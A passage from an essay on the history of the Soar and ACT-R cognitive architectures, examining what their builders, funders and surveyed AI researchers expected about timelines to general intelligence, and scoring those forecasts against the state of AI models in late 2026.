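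This was the one plan with a checkable target for broad ability, but nobody took the test as part of the programme. DARPA cancelled the second phase before it began, reportedly because it considered the plan too ambitious. The cancellation shows that DARPA lost confidence, but it does not show that the designs would have failed.

In the same period, Wray, Lebiere and colleagues (2007) proposed a system with three layers. Algorithms modelled on swarms would do the early processing, ACT-R would form and retrieve memories, and Soar would do the explicit reasoning. They regarded a tighter combination of the layers as a long-term possibility. Lebiere had spent years developing ACT-R, so the design suggests that even people committed to one architecture saw advantages in borrowing from another. It also follows the route that the 1998 panel had thought might be more fruitful.

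### What Soar's research agents could do in 2010

The fielded agents relied on hand-written rules, but students and researchers were also building agents that learned. *30th Soar workshop*, a 2010 post on the discussion site LessWrong by a visitor to the group's annual meeting, describes these learning agents. By then Soar had most of its newer memories and learning methods, and the extension for mental imagery was in development.

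Several agents learned to play simple video games. Sam Wintermute's system learned Frogger and two other Atari games. It learned much better when it could use imagery, which supports the later builders' decision to add specialised parts. Joseph Xu was working on stacking blocks in a two-dimensional world with gravity. This was harder than the blocks problems of the 1980s because the blocks could be anywhere, not just in a few fixed positions.

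Learning was much less successful in a more complicated game. Shiwali Mohan tried several ways of getting Soar to learn Infinite Mario, in which a character runs and jumps through an endless series of obstacles. The visitor got the impression that a clever graduate student could spend a year adjusting such a system and it would still play much worse than a hand-written agent. The results depended heavily on how the student chose to describe the game to Soar. Anderson and Lebiere had conceded the same difficulty for ACT-R in 2003.

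Mohan also tried teaching the agent by instruction. The agent already knew three actions, including tackling a monster and collecting a coin, and it asked which one to use when it met a new kind of object. Once a person had answered for three kinds of object, it had learned everything it could from instruction. Laird was working on a more ambitious version, in which a person would use simplified language to teach a robot to clear bombs from a building as it did the job. The robot could be real, but the bombs were virtual, and only part of the system worked at the time.

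Other projects had achieved less. Sean Bittle had tried to teach Soar useful shortcuts for a class of logical puzzles, but the visitor thought it had learned essentially nothing, or too little to justify the effort. Soar's reinforcement learning was improving steadily but still trailed the best specialised systems. Several applications used Soar only as an unusual programming language.

The visitor thought that Soar was moving forward "slowly but continuously". The account was informal, and the visitor admitted to being inexperienced with Soar and to having probably misunderstood some points, though a commenter agreed with all the summaries. The talks were progress reports by students, who tend to work on small problems because they need to finish. Even so, the work was far from the original goals. The 1987 paper had listed learning from instruction among the abilities Soar lacked. Twenty-three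 years later, an agent that could learn three facts by asking was still presented as progress at the project's own workshop.

### How funding affects the evidence

| Plan | Sponsor | Period | Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar pilots | DARPA | From 1992 | Human-like pilots for a large simulated war | 1997 exercise | Flew all US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours, without learning |
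| Panel on human behaviour | Defense Modeling and Simulation Office | 18-month study, published 1998 | Realistic people and organisations in simulations | None | Researchers carried out parts of the plan |
| Games argument | None | 2001 | Human-level characters, reached in steps | None | Small agents for several games by 2010 |
| Soar software | DARPA | 2003–04 | A more usable Soar | July 2005 for the remaining work | New releases and tools, with a merger that took longer than expected |
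| Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures | DARPA | 2005–06 | Agents with roughly a toddler's abilities | Building to start in spring 2007 | Cancelled after the design phase |

Funding encourages optimism because a researcher who promises a broadly capable agent is more likely to win a large grant than one who expects to improve a few modules. The sponsor's staff may also need an exciting goal to defend their budget. The 1998 panel had a more complicated incentive because it wanted the Defense Department to spend more on models of human behaviour, which gave it reason to stress both that the problem was hard and that money would help. It did both in its closing remarks, calling the modelling of thought and action "quite possibly the most difficult task humans have yet undertaken" and saying that important progress would continue.

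These documents give no date for general intelligence. If funding pushes researchers towards bold promises, that omission is somewhat more informative than the same omission in a cautious journal article. However, most of the documents are final reports and reviews, written after the money had been awarded. The proposals, where the temptation to promise was greatest, rarely become public. Sponsors also pay for results within a contract of a few years, so they have little use for a promise about 2030. Some may not have wanted general intelligence at all. A commenter on the *30th Soar workshop* post, who had studied Soar in the early 1990s, thought that its military sponsors cared less about a smarter AI than about one that untrained staff could use.

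## Surveys, interviews and memoirs

Researchers who leave forecast dates out of papers and grant reports may still give one when asked. Between 2009 and 2013 several people asked AI researchers when machines would match humans, and one of them put the question to John Laird. Laird and Paul Rosenbloom have since looked back on Soar in public. An answer from 2012 is evidence of what the respondent believed that year, but a memoir published in 2025 describes the 1980s with hindsight.

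### Kruel's questions to Laird

From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed experts a list of questions to find out what academics thought about the risks of AI. He told them that he was not a journalist and that the interview was for a community blog. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the email and the latest version of the questions. Kruel asked for the years by which the expert saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI that could roughly match or outdo people, "perhaps unevenly", at programming, engineering, mathematics and science. He asked the experts to assume that politics and the economy went well and that no global catastrophe halted progress.

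Such a question is hard to answer vaguely. Someone who gives 2030, 2040 and 2050 claims to know much more than someone who gives 2020, 2045 and 2200, although their middle dates are close. Laird's 2005 remark that he did not expect fully autonomous robots "for many years" would fit either set. That remark is also difficult to interpret because it involves robots' bodies, a problem Kruel's wording avoided. But Kruel's question was narrower than general intelligence, because a machine could be good at all four subjects and still be unable to look after a child.

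Kruel interviewed Laird. He published the answers on his own site, along with those of Kristinn Thórisson, who builds AI systems in Iceland, but did not copy them to LessWrong. IIIM's *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, an announcement from an Icelandic AI institute, credits the two men with helping to "dispel some concerns and misconceptions about AI". Neither the announcement nor Gyrodiot's index gives any years. The announcement suggests that Laird was not alarmed, but this doesn't indicate when he expected human-level AI, since an expert may think AI unlikely to destroy humanity either because human-level machines are far away or because they would be easy to control.

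According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), Kruel interviewed 37 experts, of whom 20 gave all three dates. Their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070, so about half of the 20 thought such AI at least as likely as not by 2035. AI Impacts does not identify Laird as one of the 20, and the medians can't be taken as his opinion. The Soar group's reluctance to name a year looks fairly ordinary, since 17 of the 37 experts did not give all three dates either.

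Two other interviewees had links to cognitive architectures. Stan Franklin had built one called LIDA, and Rosenbloom names Abram Demski among the students and programmers who contributed to Sigma, the architecture he started after leaving Soar. Neither man can speak for the people who built Soar and ACT-R in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of only 21 people at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), held in the Washington area. The conference attracted people who still pursued AI's original goal of a complete artificial mind. Eleven respondents were academics: six doctoral students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. The others included corporate researchers and a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research.

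The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey also asked about a machine that could do third-grade schoolwork, one that could do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and one that surpassed humans. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that respondents hardly agreed on the order of these milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others. Respondents who ordered the milestones differently were probably imagining very different routes to AI, so their similar dates do not amount to a shared forecast.

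The organisers also asked how the dates would change if the field received $100 billion, though some questionnaires said $1 billion because of a typing error. The respondents changed their dates by only a few years, so they seem to have thought that money was not the main constraint. They may have believed, as John McCarthy did in 1977, that the field first needed new ideas. Laird, by contrast, had complained in 2005 that most AI researchers had given up on general intelligence, which implies that more people and money would have helped.

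Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report in *How long until human-level AI?* that most respondents favoured an integrated approach over one built around a single technique. This is close to the philosophy behind Soar and ACT-R, but it does not show that anyone from those groups took part, and the organisers did not publish answers by name. Laird could have attended the conference, because its proceedings include a paper by him and three colleagues on the difficulty of evaluating human-level systems. However, very few professors filled in the questionnaire.

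The second survey was much larger. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, of whom 43 out of 88 replied
- participants in two AGI conferences held together in Oxford in December 2012, of whom 72 out of 111 replied
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, of whom 26 out of 250 replied
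- the 100 most cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied

Of 549 people, 170 (31%) replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey. It asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming no major disruption to science. It also asked which research approaches, from a list, might contribute most to reaching that point. About 42% of respondents chose integrated cognitive architectures, second to cognitive science at 48% and ahead of artificial neural networks at 40%.

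This was a respectable result for a field that its own members describe as marginal. But respondents could choose any number of approaches, so someone who expected general intelligence to come almost entirely from neural networks could choose architectures as well. The phrase "integrated cognitive architectures" also covers far more than Soar and ACT-R. Rosenbloom puts the number of architectures at about a hundred, and a supporter of any of these, or of one not yet built, could have chosen that option.

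| | AGI conference survey | Kruel's interviews | Müller and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in | 2009 | 2011–13 | 2012–13 |
| Answers | 21 | 20 full sets from 37 experts | 170 from 549 people |
| Event | AI passes a Turing test | AI roughly equals humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | AI can do most human professions as well as a typical human |
| Median year for 10% | 2020 | 2025 | 2022 |
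| Median year for 50% | 2040 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Median year for 90% | 2075 | 2070 | 2075 |

The three sets of dates are close, even though the questions describe different achievements. But they are not independent, because all three drew partly on the same small community. People at the Oxford AGI conferences supplied 42% of the answers in the largest survey. Those attendees had probably already decided that general intelligence was worth working on, and people who expected it to take longer had less reason to go.

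No member of the Soar or ACT-R groups can be identified among the respondents to either survey. The list of people who registered for the 2011 conference is public, but about half of them did not answer, and Müller and Bostrom did not publish individual replies. Their results show that many AI researchers around 2012 considered architectures a plausible route to human-level machines and expected such machines around the middle of the century, but we can't tell from these results whether architecture builders expected the same.

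### Laird since 2012

MIT Press published Laird's book, *The Soar Cognitive Architecture*, in 2012, while Kruel's series was running. In it Laird is "extremely cautious about predicting how fast advances can be achieved", though he still backs Soar. This wording is even less specific than his 2005 remark about robots, which at least gave a timescale of "many years".

A researcher can consistently bet on Soar while refusing to predict how soon it will succeed. To keep working on an architecture, he needs to believe that it is more promising than the alternatives, which may be true whether success is ten years away or a hundred. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom placed their "intellectual bets" on Soar in the same sense in 1983. By 2012 Laird had kept his bet for almost thirty years, so he undoubtedly meant it. But his persistence is weak evidence about timing, because he kept going through long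 periods when general intelligence was clearly not close.

After he retired from the University of Michigan in 2022, he appeared in two episodes of the podcast AI and You. The topics included how to recognise AGI, how large language models reason, and "where we could be in 10 years". The episode notes do not include what he said about the last topic. A ten-year outlook from the 2020s would reflect what language models had recently achieved, so it would be poor evidence of what he expected from Soar in 1985 or 2000.

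The computer scientist Tom Mitchell interviewed Laird in May 2026 for *AI Agents to Model Human Cognition with John Laird*, an episode of a podcast on the history of machine learning. Mitchell summarizes Laird's career as a forty-year effort to build an agent with the full range of human cognitive abilities. That goal matches the one in the 1987 Soar paper, and neither Mitchell's summary nor the paper gives a date for reaching it.

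Mitchell opens the series *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* by saying that people tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, and about a decade ago discovered that training them worked much better. Soar only partly fits this account. Programmers wrote the rules for its automated pilots, but chunking let some other Soar programs learn most of theirs. A guest on such a programme has good reason to explain what his approach contributed to the eventual success, rather than what he expected at the time.

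### Newell and the national interest

Rosenbloom has written the fullest account of how it felt to do the work. He began this memoir when he was about to retire and was being treated for cancer, and published it in 2025 in a journal, where his editor was Christian Lebiere of the ACT-R group.

In the memoir, he recalls that he and Laird began talking about a "General Cognitive Architecture" in 1979, while they were still graduate students. He remembers that his own part of the work then stalled for at least a year, which he spent pacing his office, walking in a nearby park and writing a program to play Othello. He knew how to turn experience into new rules, but not how to make a system do so automatically, at the right moments and in any subject. The solution was to have the system learn whenever it reached an impasse, and this became the basis of chunking in Soar.

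A very able student spent more than a year on this one mechanism, and he could not have said in advance how long it would take. If a general mind needs several more ideas of this kind, nobody can predict when it will be built by adding up the expected time for each. Rosenbloom doesn't draw this conclusion, but his experience helps explain why someone in his position would be reluctant to give a date.

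When Rosenbloom finished his thesis in 1983, he was about to accept a job at Berkeley, but Newell persuaded him to stay in Pittsburgh and work on Soar with him and Laird. A year later Rosenbloom wanted to return to California, and Laird was leaving for the Xerox research centre there. Newell was so worried about the effect on Soar, and so impressed by its potential, that he told them staying was in the national interest.

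This is the most striking sign in the recollections of how much Newell hoped for from Soar. He was far more restrained in print, as the caveats in the 1987 Soar paper show, but he could think the project extremely important without thinking it nearly finished. He was also trying to keep his two closest collaborators, which gave him a reason to use strong language. And in 1984 people commonly spoke of AI as a national matter, because Japan had announced a large programme to build intelligent computers and DARPA had responded with one of its own.

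Rosenbloom explains in a footnote that Laird reminded him of the remark at his retirement celebration, 38 years after Newell made it. Both men were there when Newell said it, so the gist is probably right, but the exact words may not be. The remark seems to imply that Newell expected Soar to matter a great deal, but it includes no date.

### Excitement and a dead end

Paul Middlebrooks interviewed Rosenbloom for the podcast *Brain Inspired* while Rosenbloom was still revising the memoir. Middlebrooks noted that the founders of AI had hoped to make major advances in the summer of 1956, and asked what people felt when Soar was being developed. According to the transcript of *BI 158 Paul Rosenbloom*, Rosenbloom replied that most of the field considers such work overly ambitious most of the time, but that those committed to it, himself included, kept asking "what's the best we can do at this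 point in time". He mentioned no target year. Middlebrooks had not asked for one, but if the group had believed general intelligence was ten years away, that would have been an obvious answer.

Rosenbloom remembers great excitement about Soar. It seemed to provide abilities that the Instructable Production System's builders had wanted but had no idea how to produce. Combining a few mechanisms kept producing new kinds of learning and planning that nobody had built in separately. By the early 1990s the Soar community had more than a hundred researchers on several continents. Rosenbloom thinks general interest in architectures peaked in the 1980s or perhaps the early 1990s.

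By the end of the military simulation work in the late 1990s, Rosenbloom was exhausted. The project had succeeded, and he still thinks it was right for Soar, but it had taken him away from basic research. He spent hours playing solitaire on his computer. During a sabbatical he tried to model emotion in Soar, but managed only a little work on frustration, which he modeled as an agent creating one subgoal inside another without making progress. He writes that he felt he was "at a dead end", and soon afterwards he stopped working on Soar.

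His explanation in the Brain Inspired interview is more specific: "I knew we weren't there yet, but I didn't know what was missing." In 1987 he and his co-authors had listed what was missing. Ten years later Soar could do many of the things on that list, at least in small demonstrations, and he could no longer say what the remaining problem was. This made forecasting harder, because he could no longer measure progress by how many items were left.

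Rosenbloom was held back partly by taste. He wanted Soar to keep one long-term memory and one way of learning, and he could not see how to go further under that restriction. Laird dropped the restriction and added more parts. The memoir also gives a practical reason for Laird's decision. The older Soar could learn facts without a separate memory, but only by interrupting its other work, and a mind needs to remember things while it works. Rosenbloom felt he had reached a dead end, but the limit was therefore in one style of design, and development of Soar continued.

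He also blames himself, writing that he lacked the "internal resources" to find a way out, so it is hard to separate his judgement of Soar from the state he was in. His decision to leave is still some evidence of his view at the time, because later events may have changed how he explains it but cannot have influenced the decision itself. One of Soar's three founders, who knew the system as well as anyone, did not see enough of a way forward in the late 1990s to stay with it.

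### The same feeling with Sigma

About ten years later Rosenbloom began Sigma, which combines ideas from Soar with methods for reasoning about probabilities. He writes that working on it at first "felt much like the early days of exploring Soar", because problems that had seemed to have no good solution suddenly had simple ones. Sigma handled several kinds of memory, some perception and neural networks with a small set of mechanisms. He then tried repeatedly to add chunking, the mechanism he had become known for, in both narrow and broad forms, but never succeeded. In the interview he called this perhaps his biggest failure with Sigma.

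Rosenbloom felt a rush of progress at the start of two projects about 25 years apart, and both times he then met an obstacle he could not get past. A new architecture makes fast progress at first because its designers chose it to solve the problems that had been bothering them. If asked for a date, Rosenbloom would probably have given a more hopeful answer in 1985 or 2010 than in 1998, although general intelligence was not obviously nearer in 1985 than in 1998.

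His field also had no good way to check such feelings. Rosenbloom recalls a series of workshops and papers on how to evaluate cognitive architectures rigorously, and thinks none truly succeeded. Laird's paper for the 2009 AGI conference dealt with the same problem. Without an agreed measure, nobody could plot how capable Soar or ACT-R had been in 1985, 1995 and 2005 and extrapolate from there.

Architecture builders found it easier to agree on design. At a symposium he organised with Rosenbloom, Lebiere showed a slide of what he thought all their systems had in common, and was surprised when everyone in the room accepted it. This grew into the Common Model of Cognition. The community later held a poll about the model, but only to choose its name. Some researchers feared that the original title, "standard model", would be used to impose a doctrine on them. The model left out emotion and reflection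 on one's own thinking, on which there was no consensus. In 2017, leading architecture builders still had not agreed on all the parts a humanlike mind requires, let alone on how long it would take to build them.

### Rosenbloom on language models

Rosenbloom had known the neural-network researchers from the beginning. He spent 1978–79 at the University of California, San Diego, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton were starting the work that revived neural networks, and Hinton later served on his thesis committee. He still did not foresee how far networks would go. After trying ChatGPT, he told Brain Inspired that it was "like magic" because he understood the technology but could not see how it did what it did.

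Rosenbloom had assumed that this boom would level off as earlier ones had, but it had gone much higher than he expected and, he said, might not have levelled off yet. He said of booms in general that "you can never tell when or why or how high", and in his view this is true even for someone who understands the method well. He was talking about other people's work, but this is the plainest reason anyone in the Soar group has given for not making forecasts.

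He did make one prediction, that the builders of neural networks would come to realise they had to combine them with other abilities in something like a cognitive architecture. He thought this need was obvious. He described language models as the best approximation so far to the subconscious, which is only one part of a mind. They don't know when they are wrong, for example. As evidence, he cited AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a network with a search through possible moves, much as Soar combines its rules with search. He also cited proposals by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, which he considered a cognitive architecture under another name.

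The main question is whether those other abilities have to be designed as separate parts or can emerge from more training. Rosenbloom left open whether an entirely trainable system might be enough. His view calls for some caution, because the theory of mind he used to identify what language models lack had also led him to expect much less from them. But other people could observe the particular weaknesses he named, and his surprise at how much the models could do isn't evidence against those weaknesses.

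| Statement | Made in | About | Kind | Date | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell on the national interest | 1984, as recalled in 2022 | Soar's potential | Implied expectation | None | None recalled |
| Laird's book | 2012 | The speed of future advances | Implied expectation | None | "Extremely cautious" |
| Rosenbloom on language models | After ChatGPT's release | Joining networks with other abilities | Conditional forecast | None | "Maybe we'll get there" |
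| Rosenbloom on the dead end | 2025 | Soar in the late 1990s | Hindsight | None | He partly blames himself |

### How later events colour the memories

Rosenbloom told Brain Inspired that the Instructable Production System was meant to hold "millions of rules". In 1977, Rychener and Newell wrote that they expected to need several thousand. Rosenbloom's figure is about a thousand times theirs, so the interview alone would make the project seem far more ambitious than its leaders had publicly said. The project's members may have talked more boldly among themselves than they wrote, or Rosenbloom may remember a larger number after 45 years of hearing about ever larger systems.

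In the memoir he calls the same project premature "by a number of decades" and suggests that large language models can to some extent be seen as a reincarnation of its idea. This is the closest his account of those years comes to a timescale, and it rests entirely on hindsight, since nobody could have known in 1977 that people would be instructing computers in ordinary English by the 2020s. If language models had failed, he might have remembered the goal as mistaken instead of early. The success of a different method makes the goal look more reasonable, but it doesn't show that production rules could have achieved it.

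Rosenbloom had time to adjust his account to these events. He submitted the memoir in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the journal accepted it in January 2024. He told Brain Inspired that he was constantly updating it. He warns readers that he discovered the theme of his career only while writing, and that "any such post hoc rationalization" deserves extra scepticism.

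Rivalry may also affect Rosenbloom's account. He said that Hinton had accused Newell and Herbert Simon of misdirecting AI for a long time, an accusation he considered completely unfair. He regarded Newell as a second father, so he has a motive to present Soar as a worthwhile stage on the way to present-day AI. His admissions that he reached a dead end, failed with chunking in Sigma and underestimated neural networks are more believable because they go against that motive.

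Accounts like these also come from the people who stayed in the field. Rosenbloom notes that Soar trained many graduate students, most of whom went on to successful careers without continuing to work on it. Some will have left because they found other interesting problems or better pay. Others may have left because they decided Soar would never become generally intelligent, or because they had joined in the 1980s expecting it to do so within ten years and it did not. The expectations of this second group would be the most useful to know, but its members had little reason to write a memoir about a system they had used for one thesis.

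Newell's writings are free of this kind of hindsight because he died in 1992, when Soar was still growing and neural networks could do very little. The remark about the national interest is an exception, since its only source is the memories of the two men he was trying to keep in Pittsburgh.

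## Scoring the expectations against what happened

Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That period ended in 1985 at the latest without such a machine, so his forecast failed. Most statements by the builders of Soar and ACT-R are harder to score because they give no date. An undated claim may still predict which kind of system would become generally intelligent (its route) or what such a system would need (its requirements). The 1987 Soar paper named no year, but its authors expected most of the missing abilities to need no major extension, so later versions of Soar can count for or against them. Timing, route and requirements are therefore scored separately below. An undated claim is marked "cannot be scored on timing", which is neither a pass nor a fail.

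### What machines could do by late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested leading models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standard it expects of human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Their colleague Anson Ho had tried to automate his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. He expected this to change by the end of the decade.

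In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmark results. None met the standard for an employee. An assistant who completes two-thirds of the work can be very useful, but somebody else has to find the missing third. The tasks were all computer work at one organisation, so the results don't show how a machine would do as a nurse or an electrician.

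In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, reached a similar view less formally. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that definition. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. It read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and joystick, and wrote six games that worked the first time. It also screened 22 business ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to build a demonstration of the best one, but he doubted that it could run the business by itself.

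Fable's weaknesses were mostly in taste and judgement. Mollick had it recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was childish. Fable fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them unprompted.

Even Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who expect very fast progress, think in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire team of human AI researchers is still to come. They think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Together, this evidence suggests that no machine could perform and learn the full range of cognitive tasks by December 2026. The best models are much closer to doing so than any Soar or ACT-R agent, and a looser definition of general intelligence could reasonably lead to a different verdict.

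### Soar's own goals as a yardstick

The five goals on Soar's website are a fair test of both kinds of system, since nobody wrote them to favour neural networks. Soar's builders accept that they can't achieve complete rationality, which would mean using all available knowledge on every task. Finding the relevant knowledge gets harder as an agent knows more, takes on more varied tasks and has less time to respond. The builders regard Soar as one approximation to complete rationality, so an occasional lapse shouldn't disqualify either kind of system.

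| Goal | Soar | Leading neural models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the full range of tasks | Agents in many fields, each with knowledge prepared for its own task | One model works in many fields but falls short of Epoch's standard for employees |
| Use appropriate forms of knowledge | Separate memories for skills, facts and past events, plus imagery | Very broad knowledge from training, with extra software for lasting memories |
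| Use the full range of problem-solving methods | Many methods, given the right knowledge | Chooses and combines methods itself, but can miss faults in the result |
| Interact with the outside world | Robots, simulated aircraft and game characters | Ordinary computer software, with less evidence about physical work |
| Learn about all aspects of its tasks and performance | Several ways to learn during a task, mostly shown in narrow fields | Learns unfamiliar environments quickly, but does most of its training beforehand |

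The first goal extends to "extremely difficult" problems. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had already helped to solve long-open problems. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of computer software, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

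Soar does worst on this first goal because people still have to supply so much of what each agent knows. Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, used ChatGPT to translate a model that does nothing but count between the two architectures. Experts had to correct its drafts before the translations worked. The team also blames the complex coding that both architectures require for slowing their adoption. (The team used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now very old, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much of that coding AI could take over today.)

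The comparison is closest on learning. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out what to do. No Soar agent described earlier could learn so flexibly, but a Soar agent can turn one experience into a permanent rule while it works. Laird, Wray and colleagues point out in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* that transformers, the networks behind language models, learn beforehand from large existing datasets. They explore training a transformer in real time on an agent's own experience, as a learning and memory component for an architecture such as Soar.

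By their own yardstick, then, Soar's builders have seen other people's systems come closer to most of their goals than Soar did.

### Every expectation and its outcome

The table covers claims about general ability, architecture and pace, along with the main deadlines in funded plans. It leaves out judgements that people made only with hindsight and delivery dates for software.

| Speaker | Year | Claim | Kind | Hedge | Outcome |
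|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will be chess champion within ten years | Dated forecast | The rules must allow it | Wrong by thirty years, and brute force won |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years | Dated forecast | None | Wrong on timing, but AI now does this |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Critics will accept a computer's music within ten years | Dated forecast | None | Too vague to mark |
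| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most psychological theories will be programs, or statements about programs, within ten years | Dated forecast | None | Wrong |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Machines will handle the whole human range of problems | Implied expectation | "A visible future" | Cannot be scored on timing |
| Simon | 1960 or 1965 | Machines will be able to do any human work within twenty years | Dated forecast | People keep a comparative advantage in some jobs | Wrong |
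| Newell | 1972 | Psychologists will have found the mind's essential structure by 1992 | Dated, about psychology | Irony | Wrong, if he meant it |
| McCarthy | 1977 | AI needs breakthroughs and will take five to 500 years | Conditional forecast | The width of the range | Open until 2477 |
| Rychener and Newell | 1977 | A small system can grow by instruction into a generally intelligent one | Implied expectation | "It may not happen quickly" | Cannot be scored on timing; the project ended in 1979 |
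| Newell | 1984 | Work on Soar is in the national interest | Implied expectation | None recalled | Cannot be scored on timing |
| Laird and colleagues | 1987 | Most missing abilities will need no major extension | Implied expectation | "Most" | Cannot be scored on timing; partly wrong on requirements |
| Tambe and colleagues | 1990 | Chunking is a general learning mechanism | Implied expectation | "Hypothesis" | Cannot be scored on timing; Soar later gained other learning mechanisms |
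| Tambe and colleagues | 1990 | Parallel computers could offset the cost of many rules | Technical prediction | "We speculate" | Cannot be scored on timing; better matching helped first |
| Rosenbloom and colleagues | 1991 | Soar's rule capacity may grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years | Dated, but technical | "May" | Largely right by 1995 |
| Rosenbloom and colleagues | 1991 | Soar's slow reactions will soon be fixed | Dated, but technical | "Near future" | Partly right; some learned rules stayed slow |
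| Rosenbloom and colleagues | 1991 | Accumulating results in one architecture leads to general intelligence | Implied expectation | "Gradually" | Cannot be scored on timing; others reached breadth by another route |
| Doorenbos and colleagues | 1992 | A learning system might handle 100,000 rules | Technical prediction | They asked it as a question | Cannot be scored on timing; seven programs did it by 1995 |
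| DARPA | 1990s | Simulated pilots will take part in a 1997 exercise | Dated plan | None | Met, but without learning |
| Anderson | 1996 | Intelligence is many small units of knowledge | Implied expectation | The details need working out | Cannot be scored on timing; unresolved as psychology |
| National Research Council panel | 1998 | Combining architectures will bring rapid progress | Implied expectation | "Promises" | Cannot be scored on timing |
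| National Research Council panel | 1998 | One architecture will not meet every modelling need | Undated prediction | "Not likely" | Cannot be scored on timing; none has yet |
| Laird and van Lent | 2001 | Games will make human-level AI worth paying for | Implied expectation | None | Cannot be scored on timing |
| Anderson and Lebiere | 2003 | More applications and some redesign will fill ACT-R's gaps | Implied expectation | New parts may not fit | Cannot be scored on timing |
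| Anderson and Lebiere | 2003 | People combine knowledge by a mechanism that involves symbols | Prediction about psychology | "More or less" | Cannot be scored on timing; unresolved |
| Anderson and Lebiere | 2003 | Broad tests will help psychology mature | Conditional forecast | All schools must take part | Cannot be scored on timing |
| McClelland and colleagues | 2003 | Symbolic theories will improve by borrowing from neural networks | Undated prediction | "Most likely" | Cannot be scored on timing; the transformer proposal for Soar fits |
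| Yang and Bringsjord | 2003 | A mind needs more than ordinary computation | Claim about requirements | None | Cannot be scored on timing; programs can now converse |
| DARPA | 2005 | Teams will start building agents with a toddler's abilities in 2007 | Dated plan | None | DARPA cancelled it first |
| Laird | 2005 | Fully autonomous androids are "many years" away | Loose forecast | "Many" | Right about the next few years, with no later limit to test |
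| Respondents to three surveys | 2009–13 | A 10% chance of three AI milestones by 2020, 2022 and 2025 | Dated forecasts | The probability | 0.01 each, as explained below |
| Laird | 2012 | Nobody should be confident about the speed of advances | Refusal to forecast | "Extremely cautious" | Nothing to score |
| Soar's manual and website | Current | Soar should support the full range of tasks | Implied expectation | "Ultimately" | Cannot be scored on timing |
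| Rosenbloom | After ChatGPT | The language-model boom would level off as others had | Implied expectation | He admitted surprise | Cannot be scored on timing; no levelling off yet |
| Rosenbloom | After ChatGPT | Networks will have to join with other abilities | Conditional forecast | "Maybe" | Cannot be scored on timing; partly borne out |

In their own statements about general intelligence, the architecture builders gave no date that anyone could check. They gave dates only for smaller technical matters, and those forecasts were fairly accurate.

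### Scoring a probability

Forecasts that give a probability can be scored more finely than right or wrong, usually with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Simon stated no probabilities, but if his "will be capable" meant certainty, his twenty-year forecast scores (1 − 0)² = 1.

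Forecasters get the best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 10% and reports it has an expected score of 0.09. Reporting 50% to look open-minded raises this to 0.25.

Alexander Kruel's question to John Laird could have provided a suitable forecast, but LessWrong's *interview series on risks from ai* includes Laird's name and none of his dates, so there is no *p* to put in the formula. The group as a whole can serve as an example instead, since AI Impacts gives 2025 as its median year for a 10% chance of human-level technical AI. If no such AI existed by the end of 2025, that forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If one did, it scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Ho's attempt to automate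 his job, soon after the deadline, suggests that none existed. But Kruel's wording allowed AI's abilities to be uneven, so someone impressed by its mathematics could argue that one did.

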